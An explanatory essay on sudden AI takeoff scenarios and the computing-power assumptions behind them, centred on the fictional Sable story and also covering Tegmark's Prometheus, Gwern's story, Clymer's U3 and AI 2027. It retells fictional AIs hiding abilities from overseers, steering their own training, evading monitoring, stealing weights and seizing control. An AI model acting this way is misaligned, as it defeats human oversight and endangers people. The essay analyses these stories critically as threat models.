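# Sudden AI takeoff scenarios and what they assume about computing power

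## What is an AI takeoff, and where does computing power come in?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Writers on AI risk care about this period because any attempt to test, correct, switch off or regulate such an AI would have to come before the takeoff ends. A takeoff lasting thirty years would leave time to make mistakes and try again, while one lasting thirty hours could finish before anyone outside the company building the AI had heard of it.

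Many of the best-known takeoff stories depend on computing power. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe Sable, a fictional AI that runs on a very large number of chips at once and becomes much more capable. Other writers imagine an AI that copies itself thousands of times, or one that rewrites its own software until the same machines do far more. Whether any of this could happen depends partly on how companies make and run their models, and partly on whether an argument from the 1960s holds.

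### How long, and what shape

"Fast" and "slow" describe how long a takeoff lasts. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, though writers draw the line in different places. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, used three bands. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to one of the book's chapters, lists them as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A three-month takeoff is therefore fast by the first definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

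A takeoff is discontinuous if it breaks sharply from the earlier trend and continuous if it does not. The AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French research centre, distinguishes this from speed, because rapid progress can follow a predictable pattern and slow progress can contain a surprising breakthrough.

Even if AI progress is smooth, there may not be time to react, because a continuous takeoff can also be fast. Suppose an AI's ability is scored with human level at 100, and the last two doublings before that level took sixteen months and then eight. If each doubling continues to take half as long as the one before, the score reaches 200 four months after human level, 400 after six months and 800 after seven. This takeoff is continuous because even in the steepest month the score rises by only 2 or 3 per cent a day, and anyone who had noticed the doubling times halving could have predicted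 the curve. A takeoff can also be discontinuous and slow. For example, an AI's score might rise by five points a year for years, jump overnight from 100 to 200, and then take another forty years to reach 800.

*The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, cites a small example of such rapid progress. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human. Go has two advantages that most research lacks: a program can play itself as often as its chips allow, and every game ends with a clear result.

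### The intelligence explosion

The classic reason to expect a takeoff comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
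3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The original implies but does not state a loop between the third and fourth steps. Ord (2026) describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. One AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including building AI. This is now usually called recursive self-improvement. In current usage, an intelligence explosion happens when this loop accelerates AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less.

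The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, which designs one 5 per cent better again, then the next gain is 2.5 per cent, and so on. The loop runs for ever, but ability levels off about a fifth above the first machine's. Ord therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" to include cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Whether the gains grow or shrink from round to round is an empirical question, which economists and others have tried to model with growth equations.

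The 1965 argument also doesn't include a timetable. The speed of the explosion depends heavily on what Ord calls the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. If every improvement needs a new model, and a new model needs months of computation, then the explosion cannot finish within hours, however clever the designer is. Scenarios in which it does must assume improvements that don't require months of computation.

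Computing power was part of the argument from the start. In an earlier version, Good (1962) proposed showing a machine how it was built and then having it design a successor that was both larger and "far more economical", which covers both more hardware and better use of it. In the 1965 paper, he answered a critic who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains are easier to produce by having children. Good replied that at double the cost the machine would fairly probably be ultraintelligent, but he gave no calculation for this. He also expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working simultaneously, because the brain works that way to a far greater extent than any computer of his day. Later in the paper, he allowed that reliable components might make this unnecessary.

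### What the chips do

The chips in today's version of the argument are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for computer graphics and do many calculations at once. AI companies use them for both training compute, the computation needed to make a model, and inference compute, the computation needed to run the finished model, for instance to answer someone's question.

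According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the computation for one leading model costs about $500 million. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly two to six each year.

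Companies spend on this scale because of scaling laws, which are regular relationships researchers have measured between a model's performance and its size, data and computation. These laws let a developer estimate in advance how much a bigger run will improve performance. They are less helpful for predicting particular skills. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe how models' ability to add large numbers jumped sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, while overall performance was improving steadily.

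Inference used to be cheap and attract little interest, but reasoning models changed that. These models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. In tests, one such model, s1, did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it used more computation per answer. A model's ability is therefore no longer fixed when its training ends, but depends partly on how much its owner is willing to spend on each problem.

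How much extra chips help depends on whether a problem's steps are parallel or serial. Parallel steps can run at the same time on different chips, just as a thousand people can test every combination of a thousand-combination lock in the time it takes to test one. Serial steps must run in order because each uses the result of the one before, as in a long calculation. Adding people to such a calculation helps little, but a faster calculator speeds it up. A chain of thought is largely serial, because each new piece of text builds on the text before it. Chips can share the work of producing one piece, but they cannot start the next until that piece exists.

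Software may have an advantage in both speed and parallel work. Salamon (2011) pointed out that biological minds run at a fixed rate, whereas a software mind can think faster by moving to faster hardware. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, though this ratio is a poor guide to the speed of thought because a large model needs an enormous number of switchings to produce a single word. MIRI also writes that giving an AI ten times the computing power is "sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs". Connecting more GPUs does not guarantee parallel scaling, which is a gain in ability from running an AI on more machines at once. The size of that gain depends on how much of the problem can be worked on without waiting for other parts to finish.

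Human research gives a reason for caution here. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, judged that 10,000 people researching something for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people researching it for ten. Insights are rare, experiments take time to set up and run, and nobody can move ahead until the results are in.

### Three routes to a sudden gain

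Takeoff scenarios describe three ways computing power leads to a sudden gain in ability: running more copies of an AI, having it think more about each problem, and running better software on the same chips.

Copying is the simplest route. A company that has trained one capable AI can run as many copies as its chips will hold, without training each one separately. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. For neural networks, the difference is orders of magnitude, according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, an essay on the LessWrong forum. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs eight chips to run, the same chips can run 12,500 copies once training ends. If each copy did the work of a good researcher, the company would gain the equivalent of 12,500 researchers almost immediately. But the copies work in parallel, so this route helps most with work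 that divides easily.

An AI can use more inference compute on each problem by following one line of reasoning for longer, or by trying many and keeping the best. This doesn't require changing the model, so performance can improve as soon as someone assigns the chips. The gain lasts only as long as the chips stay assigned, unless the AI's conclusions are used to train it or improve its software.

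Better software gets more out of each chip. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. In takeoff scenarios, the AI itself finds software improvements, which help it find more. When this happens with little or no growth in the stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson argue that the first AIs able to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, "even with fixed computing power".

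The gains from these routes multiply together. Ord expresses the total amount of AI labour as the computing power devoted to the work times the efficiency of the software. With software ten times as efficient and three times the chips, the owner gets thirty times the labour, which can go toward running more copies or longer thinking. He warns that this quantity leaves out intelligence. Thirty times as many competent mathematicians may still miss what one better mathematician would see. But an AI could put some of that labour into making its successors smarter, so he regards models that count only efficiency as something of a lower bound.

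### Hardware overhang

Adding chips takes a long time because someone has to manufacture them, house them and find electricity for them. A sudden takeoff is easier to imagine if there is already a hardware overhang, meaning a stock of installed chips that a new method could use at once. AI Impacts' reference page *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with a world in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AI stays rare for a while.

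Sandberg argued that the speed of a takeoff depends on whether AI is held back by a shortage of hardware or by a missing idea. If hardware is short, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can afford to run it. Little computing power will be left for more copies, and later progress can go no faster than the supply of new hardware. If an idea is missing, hardware keeps accumulating while researchers look for it. If the stock doubles every year and the idea comes ten years after the first machine that could have run it, there is room for about a thousand copies on the first day, or for fewer copies that are bigger or faster. He concluded that pessimists about software should expect a late and very sharp takeoff, and that a late but smooth one is hard to argue for coherently.

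When he wrote, the link between better hardware and better AI looked weak in many fields. It has become much stronger since, because most of the past decade's progress came from larger training runs. Companies now buy chips as fast as they can and use them, so few machines sit idle until someone has a new idea. This is closer to his hardware-limited case.

Chips already in use can be reassigned, however, and there are many of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia GPU used as a common unit) at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Roughly half of its computing power in 2025 went to serving users. The median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6 million, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total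 above 15 million. A new method that got ten times as much out of each chip would increase the output of all these chips as fast as their owners could install it. *Computing Overhang*, a LessWrong reference entry, describes the extreme version, in which new algorithms let a human-level AI run on a small fraction of the easily available hardware.

Training a model takes much more computing power than running a copy of it. Even a company that used all its chips for training therefore has another reserve when training ends, since the same chips can run many copies. Long reasoning shrinks that reserve, because a copy that thinks for hours about each problem occupies its chips for hours.

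The main doubt about the overhang argument came up early, in the online discussion of Bostrom's chapter under *Superintelligence 6*. One participant asked why, if extra hardware is cheap and useful, developers would not have used it already on the way to human level. Another reader added that an overhang can be used only once, because growth from that source ends when the AI has filled the available chips. Someone replied that the right algorithm might be so unlike its predecessors that extra hardware does nothing for AI until the algorithm exists and a great deal afterwards. The same person admitted that this sudden change in the usefulness of hardware would also need an explanation. Another suggestion was that a human-level AI could earn or steal computing power that its makers never had. This is more plausible for a very small team than for a project that already has a government's budget.

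## What does the Sable scenario assume about parallel computing?

Sable gets its sudden gain in ability from chips that its maker already has. In Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a new training method that lets one AI think with 200,000 GPUs at once. One night on those chips gives the AI abilities that the company neither expects nor notices. The number of chips is realistic, at about 12 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but it is much less clear that one AI could make good use of them all.

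### The story

A company called Galvanic has just trained Sable, a new reasoning model. (Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, published before the book, calls the company DeepAI.) To test Sable, Galvanic runs it overnight on hard mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, Sable gets 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours and devotes about 13,000 parallel lines of thought to the mathematics. It uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its own methods of thinking, because its training reinforced a tendency to seek knowledge.

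After an hour, Sable thinks so differently that Galvanic's monitoring no longer works reliably. Alexander repeats the book's analogy of someone who stops explaining storms by lightning-throwing gods and starts explaining them by electricity. An alarm for thoughts about gods would miss thoughts about electricity.

Galvanic trained Sable not to plan an escape, but that training doesn't carry over to the new way of thinking. Sable now sees that it could achieve more without the company's restrictions. It has no direct internet access, but it knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day on its answers. It therefore writes answers that will strengthen the habits it wants later copies to have. It proves a few modest theorems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which it could produce, because that would attract attention. The engineers are pleased with the results, carry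 out the training and, days later, release Sable to corporate customers.

The copies at those companies begin to cooperate. They steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and obtain 2,000 GPUs to run one unmonitored copy continuously. This copy coordinates the others. It tries to improve itself but finds that it can't do so safely, because further training might change its goals and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead, it secretly replaces a smaller model, Sable-mini, with a version of its own design just before Galvanic releases it to the public.

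Over the next five months, Sable gathers money, helpers and influence, and then starts sabotaging rival AI companies. Later it causes a pandemic. People need Sable-mini to design treatments, so they give it every GPU in the world, and robots replace the workers who have died. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to write a better version of itself that keeps its goals. That version improves itself again, and the process soon produces a superintelligence. Humanity dies out, either because the superintelligence kills people deliberately or as a side effect of its industry.

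If the overnight run counts as the start, this takeoff lasts three years, which is too long to be a fast takeoff. But it is discontinuous, with one jump on the first night and another at the end. Parallel computing matters mainly to the first jump.

### What is new about Sable

Sable combines three abilities that earlier AIs in the story lack. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes for a video version of the story, quotes the passages that introduce them.

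Sable has a long-term memory, so it can use what it works out in the first hour during the other fifteen. Current language models mostly start each task from the same weights and know only what they learned in training and what is in the text they are given.

Sable also reasons in vectors, each a list of 16,384 numbers. Ordinary language models already calculate with such lists internally, but a reasoning model has to turn each result into a word or part of a word before it takes the next step. Sable mostly skips this conversion. Yudkowsky and Soares based this feature on research from late 2024, which was starting to show that models could do more when they did not have to reason in words. Vectors also make monitoring harder, because nobody can read them directly.

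The most important assumption is what Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law", which means that adding machines makes Sable itself more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the result to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn", rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. The method is new, and nobody at Galvanic knows what abilities it will produce.

The comparison with brains assumes that the GPUs can coordinate their work. Suppose every GPU carries one stream of thought. In the time one stream produces a vector, the others together produce about 200,000, so each stream could use only a tiny part of the others' output. The system has to pick out the important results, settle conflicts between them and deliver each one to the streams that can use it. Large human organisations have the same problem and solve it badly, with reports and meetings. The parallel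 scaling law in effect assumes that Galvanic has solved it well for 200,000 streams at once.

### Fourteen thousand years in one night

Yudkowsky and Soares measure the overnight run in human time. Sable thinks 100 vectors a second on each GPU, and 16 hours is 57,600 seconds, so the total is

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1.152 trillion vectors.

The conversion to years counts each vector as one English word and assumes a person who thinks 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day. That is 192,000 words a day, or about 70 million a year. At that rate, one trillion words would take about 14,000 years, and the unrounded total about 16,400.

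The same calculation gives a very different impression for a single GPU:

| | One GPU | 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors per second | 100 | 20 million |
| Vectors in 16 hours | 5.76 million | 1.152 trillion |
| Human thinking time | 30 days | about 16,400 years |

Each stream thinks only 30 times as fast as the imaginary person, and the rest of the total comes from running 200,000 streams at once. This is like Galvanic hiring 200,000 people for a month, which is a large research effort but very different from one person thinking since the last ice age. Sandberg's doubt that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of time also applies here, where the ratio of researchers to time is even higher.

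How useful the millennia are depends on whether the parallel streams share what they learn. If they don't, Sable has 200,000 separate month-long attempts. Experiments have found that many parallel attempts are still valuable when a correct answer is easy to recognise. But most of Sable's attempts will repeat one another's work. If the streams share everything they learn, each can build on what the others have found.

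Even if the streams share their work perfectly, a chain of reasoning in which every step needs the one before can't be longer than 5.76 million vectors, the most one stream can produce in the time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper, lists mathematical reasoning among the problems whose steps can't be divided efficiently among parallel streams. Extra streams can still help in mathematics, just as different people can prove different lemmas (the smaller results from which a large proof is built). But the paper's claim fits poorly with a scenario in which running many streams at once produces a mind that could prove the Riemann hypothesis overnight.

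The change in Sable's thinking is harder to explain than the mathematics, because it comes after only one hour. In that hour, each GPU produces 360,000 vectors, equivalent to less than two days of human thought. The 200,000 GPUs combined produce the equivalent of about a thousand years. A person rarely replaces their whole way of thinking in two days, so the scene is plausible only if Sable can combine the GPUs' work into something like a shared intellectual history.

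The calculation may underestimate Sable because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a vector can hold more than a word. Picking one word out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, while a vector of 16,384 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 262,144 bits. Most of that space might hold nothing useful, and nobody knows how many words a vector is worth. But if it were worth 100, a single GPU would do about eight years of human thinking in the night. That much uninterrupted work by one very able mind would be impressive even without any sharing. The number of words a vector is worth therefore matters more to the depth of Sable's thought than the number of GPUs does.

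Treating each GPU as a separate brain is also a simplification. In the story, Sable's weights take up eight terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would fill about a hundred H100s or a smaller number of some later chip. On H100s, the 200,000 brains would be about 2,000 copies, each following many lines of thought at once, and the totals would stay the same. If a copy could use all its chips to run a single line of thought a hundred times faster, that line could do about eight human years of thinking in the night, but a parallel scaling law doesn't provide that gain in serial speed.

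### Alexander's objection

Alexander, who worked with the team behind the rival scenario *AI 2027*, objects to parallel scaling, which he writes in his review "feels like a deus ex machina". He says he is no expert, but he doesn't think anything like it currently exists. He doesn't find it especially implausible, but he considers it an unjustified extra assumption. It takes the story from the future that moderates like him imagine, where many competing AIs improve gradually over years, to the one MIRI imagines, where a single AI goes from safe to dangerous at a specific moment.

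He then argues that if the authors think parallel scaling is likely, they should have spent more time defending it, because it is their main disagreement with everyone else. If they don't think it is likely, he asks why they included it except "to rig the game in their favor".

Alexander is right that the assumption is important, but he goes a little too far in doubting that anything like it exists. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) describes a technique in which a model processes several altered versions of the same input at once and combines the results. The gains grow with the logarithm of the number of streams, so each doubling helps by the same amount, and going from 100,000 streams to 200,000 would help no more than going from one to two. The Sable scenario requires much better returns, or modest gains that happen to carry Sable past some important threshold.

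The scaling law in the story is also hard to reconcile with its discoverers' surprise. If Galvanic had tried Sable on 200 GPUs, then on 2,000 and 20,000, it should have had some warning of what Sable would do on 200,000. An early version of the method would probably also have worked badly, and the company would have spent months improving it. The jump in the story requires that Galvanic skipped most of these steps or that the smaller runs were misleading.

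The smaller runs could well be misleading, because scaling laws are poor at predicting specific skills such as planning around one's overseers. AI companies have also found new ways to use computation before, as they did with reasoning models. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made the video version, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, and its page of sources cites test results from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as a real example of a single run that yielded huge progress. That precedent makes a new scaling method more believable, but it is weaker support for a parallel one, because reasoning models such as o1 gain mainly by thinking for longer, in series.

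### The authors' reasons

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their choices on the book's website. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they answer that it is "plausible and easy to write". They set the story close to the present because every further year would have needed more invented technology, and every invention would have been another chance to be wrong. They also offer three other ways in which it could have begun:

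- Researchers make a breakthrough in memory, lifelong learning or learning from less data.
- Progress stalls for years, until someone finds an algorithm that works much better than anything before it.
- There is no breakthrough at all. AIs improve gradually and take over more of the economy, people patch the problems as they appear, and on some ordinary Tuesday the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they act together.

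None of these beginnings needs parallel scaling, and the last involves no sudden gain in ability. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their case rests on the arguments in Part I, not on the details of the story. The *Resources for Part II* page notes that a story can be very unlikely even when each choice in it is plausible. For example, ten independent choices that are each 80 per cent likely all come true only about 11 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares treat only the ending as a prediction, and compare it to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where anyone can predict the winner even though nobody can predict the moves.

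*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* says that humans crossed some important boundary that chimpanzees did not. Its best guess is that a similar boundary lies between modern AIs and AIs able to develop their own technologies. It uses a nuclear chain reaction to illustrate how similar systems can have very different effects. If each neutron leads to 0.98 new ones, the reaction falls to about 13 per cent of its starting strength after a hundred rounds, but if each leads to 1.02, it grows more than sevenfold. The paper says that its argument doesn't require a sudden jump like this in AI, but that the story includes one because that is the expected outcome.

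This partly answers Alexander. Parallel scaling stands in for whatever breakthrough carries the first AI across the boundary, so Yudkowsky and Soares needn't believe in this particular one. But the chain reaction supports only part of what happens that night. It shows how a small difference matters when each round feeds the next, which fits Sable's work on its own methods of thinking. It gives no reason to expect that connecting more GPUs would start such a process. Yudkowsky and Soares have explained why they wanted a jump in the story, but they haven't shown that more chips would cause one. The If Anyone Builds It website answers eight questions about Part II, none of them about parallel scaling.

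*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says the story was meant to be "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario", not an unusually fast one. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have gone straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. The article calls this version entirely plausible but less believable to readers. It would be a fast takeoff as well as a discontinuous one, and it would depend even more on what happens during the night.

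The authors agree with their critics that Galvanic chose to do the large run. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* describes what the company should have done when it saw warning signs, including the option to have "simply not wired together so many GPUs". The authors think real companies would be less careful than Galvanic.

### A version with separate copies

In March 2026, AI in Context released a video based on the book. 80,000 Hours announced the video in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). The video's makers interviewed Soares for five hours, then changed the story in several places, partly to fit it into 40 minutes and partly to make Sable more like existing AIs.

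Their Sable reasons in tokens, the words and pieces of words that current models produce, and runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind. It also fine-tunes its own weights, or trains them further, whereas the book's Sable influences the training that Galvanic carries out. The makers write in their notes that the book's vector reasoning and parallel scaling could plausibly arrive within a few years, but that they wanted to show that "you don't necessarily need major architectural breakthroughs" for a dangerous situation.

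Fine-tuning can partly replace the parallel scaling described in the book. If thousands of copies each work on a different problem and the model is then trained on their best results, every later copy starts with what the earlier ones learned. Companies already train models on text written by other models, so this is a much smaller step from current practice than parallel scaling. It is also slower, because the copies can pool what they learn only when a round of training ends. Another drawback is that training a model on its own output can reinforce mistakes along with discoveries.

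The video therefore no longer assumes that 200,000 chips can behave as one brain. It assumes instead that an AI can choose its own training material well enough to become much more capable, which is easier to believe. How quickly events unfold now depends on how long each round of training takes.

### Which parts of the plot need parallel scaling?

Most of the plot would survive without it.

| Step in the story | Does it need parallel scaling? |
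|---|---|
| Sable becomes far more capable in one night than Galvanic expects | Yes, or another breakthrough of similar size |
| Its way of thinking changes within an hour | Yes, since each GPU has done less than two human days of thinking |
| It hides its ability and influences its own training | No, if the model is capable enough to begin with |
| Its copies cooperate and steal the weights | No |
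| Sable-mini designs treatments for the sick | No, since each patient is a separate job |
| No rival AI is strong enough to interfere | Partly, because Sable's lead comes from the jump |
| Sable reaches superintelligence after three years | No, since this comes from understanding its own workings |

The later chapters rely little on parallel scaling, as the escape shows. The stolen copy runs on 2,000 GPUs, 1 per cent of the number used overnight, and would need about 67 days of continuous work to think as many vectors as Sable did in those 16 hours. If the law holds, this copy should be much weaker than Sable was that night. It keeps its advantage through what training preserved in its weights and the many other copies that do separate work for it.

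Sable eventually becomes superintelligent by writing better software. By then it has had access to far more than 200,000 GPUs, but it was held back because it could not improve itself and be sure of keeping its goals. In the story, then, a huge supply of chips is not enough to produce superintelligence until Sable solves this scientific problem.

Without the jump in the first night, the story would begin very differently. Galvanic would have met weaker versions of Sable first, and might have caught some of them hiding what they could do. Its competitors would probably have AIs of similar ability, which could help detect Sable or join it. Alexander thinks this matters because companies would have some time to test their AIs and catch early signs of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to make little difference to later stages of the story, since a group of AIs could carry out the same kind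 of plan as one.

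## How do other takeoff stories turn computing power into sudden ability?

Most takeoff stories don't rely on a parallel scaling law. Their AIs copy themselves, think faster than people or rewrite their own software, and a few steal the machines they need. The older stories barely mention how many chips this takes. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives figures for almost everything. In its scenario, 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer make research only four times as fast.

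### Vinge's dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied intelligence to computing power in his novella *True Names* (1981). Two hackers fight an opponent called the Mailman, and their minds expand as they take over more of the world's networked processors. The Mailman is a security program that a government project left running. It answers messages only after long delays because it lacks the computing power to imitate a person in real time.

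In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought it would probably surprise even the researchers who built it, and imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He thought everything that followed might happen within months or days.

Vinge also raised a good objection in the essay to relying on speed alone. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If it wouldn't, faster chips can't turn every mind into a superintelligence, however long they run.

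### Bostrom's three forms and one ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* separates three things that "far more intelligent" could mean:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group.
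- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Chips provide speed and numbers fairly directly, but quality is harder to get from them, as Vinge's dog example shows. Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually develop the other two. He also suggested that a collective might become a single mind if its members were connected closely enough, which is roughly what Sable's first night requires.

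To explain how fast a takeoff would be, Bostrom used a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. Once the AI contributes more than they do, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the effort grows as the AI gets better.

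Suppose effort is proportional to ability after the crossover, and the first doubling of ability takes a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, every later doubling also takes a year. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling, the next two take six months and three months, and ability would in theory become infinite after two years. If recalcitrance doubles each time, the next two doublings take two years and four years.

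Computing power affects both parts of the ratio. More chips let the AI do more design work, and if extra chips directly make it more capable, recalcitrance stays low as long as there are chips to add. Bostrom also expected unread text to help, since an AI that learned to read well could quickly absorb the internet. Today's models read much of the internet during training, so they use up most of that advantage before any takeoff.

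The formula is nearly true by definition, because recalcitrance can only be measured by how much progress a given effort produces. It therefore can't predict a fast takeoff without other evidence. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, mainly because he saw several ways recalcitrance could be low around human level.

### Two stories that take days

The physicist Max Tegmark begins *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a large company. Their AI, Prometheus, is worse than people at most things but very good at programming AI. One Friday they have it start reprogramming itself. It finishes version 2.0 by 10 a.m. and version 5.0 by 2 p.m., and by nightfall version 10.0 is good enough to earn money. The team rents cloud computers and has Prometheus do small online jobs, which pay more than the computers cost. The team then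 moves on to films, technology companies, news and finally politics.

Prometheus therefore gets better software first and more chips later. The software step is the difficult one, because three redesigns in four hours, or one every 80 minutes, leave no time for a full training run. Prometheus would have to find large improvements that need little retraining and test each one within an hour.

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, has a more ordinary beginning. A researcher runs an automated search for better learning algorithms, and one of the resulting models is much more capable than anyone intended. It was trained on a lot of text about AI, including stories about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it concludes that it could get more reward by behaving like that AI. It escapes through security holes,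 spreads to other computers and uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for more.

Gwern links many of the steps to real machine-learning papers, so the individual steps are often more believable than the whole plot. The weak point is the hardware, because chips in a datacentre exchange data over very fast connections, while hacked computers around the world have to use the internet. The hacked computers could run many separate copies of a small model, but they would be a poor substitute for a datacentre if the AI needed to train a much larger model or think as a single mind.

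### Two stories inside AI companies

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. In the story, a company called OpenEye trains its models to complete long tasks on a computer and reinforces whatever works. The models take over more of the company's research, and one called U3 begins to think in a form that people can't read. U3 secretly gains control of OpenEye's systems, sends copies of itself elsewhere, provokes a war between the United States and China, and releases engineered diseases.

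U3 starts with the company's chips and gets better through training that its predecessors helped to design. That is a realistic way for an AI to become excellent at programming, where a computer can check the result. For Clymer's story to work, the training must also make U3 excellent at military strategy and biology, where checking takes much longer.

*AI 2027* has a similar setting but tracks computing power in much more detail. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of models to speed up its own research. In early 2027, its Agent-2 model helps discover two methods that lead to Agent-3. One method lets the AI think in vectors and keep a long-term memory, much as Sable does.

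The second method resembles the fine-tuning in the video version of Sable. OpenBrain has Agent-3 think about a problem for a long time, or runs many copies on it, and then trains the model to reach the best results quickly. The improved model can do even better when given extra time, so the company repeats the process.

By September 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests. The staff find evidence that something is wrong, and the story splits into two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, they continue. OpenBrain starts using 400,000 copies of Agent-5 in November, which the AI Futures Project describes as a "near-perfect hive mind", and superintelligence arrives in December.

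### Why 200,000 fast copies give only a fourfold speed-up

In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. Each superhuman programmer needs about four copies working together, so they match 50,000 of the best human programmers, all working 30 times as fast. Algorithmic progress, the discovery of better ways to use the same computing power, becomes four times as fast. Total AI progress becomes only twice as fast, because about half of it normally comes from adding chips, and chips don't arrive any faster.

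The number is small mainly because programming is only part of research. Someone also has to choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. If writing code took up half of research time, writing it 100 times as fast would only make research about twice as fast.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect a bit more than that because abundant programmers can also make better use of the chips. The programmers can prepare the next experiment before the last one finishes, find bugs before a run begins and stop hopeless runs early. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply their guesses for these gains to get 5.8, which they round down to 5. The story uses 4 for March.

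They then consider an AI that can do all of the research, including choosing the experiments. The company has 30 times as many AI researchers as it had human ones, and they all work 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but the estimated speed-up is about 26:

| Change | Effect on research speed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times as fast | × 30 | 30 |
| Each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought | × 0.22 | about 7 |
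| There are 30 times as many researchers | × 3 | about 20 |
| All are as good as the company's best | × 2.5 | about 50 |
| Copies share the same blind spots | × roughly 0.5 | about 26 |

The second row has the largest effect. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast plans an experiment sooner, but the chips still take as long to run it. To estimate the loss, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from informal polls. The median answer from six AI safety researchers was that they would work at 60 per cent of their usual speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more chips, and then extended the estimate to a thirtieth of the computing power.

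The estimates in the other rows are also rough. The figure for better researchers comes from asking eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo and Lifland call the figure for blind spots a wild guess. Another method gave them a speed-up of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. A third gave 24, close to the 26 in the table, and they settled on 25. Waiting for experiments clearly limits what extra labour can do, but the evidence could support a speed-up several times higher or lower.

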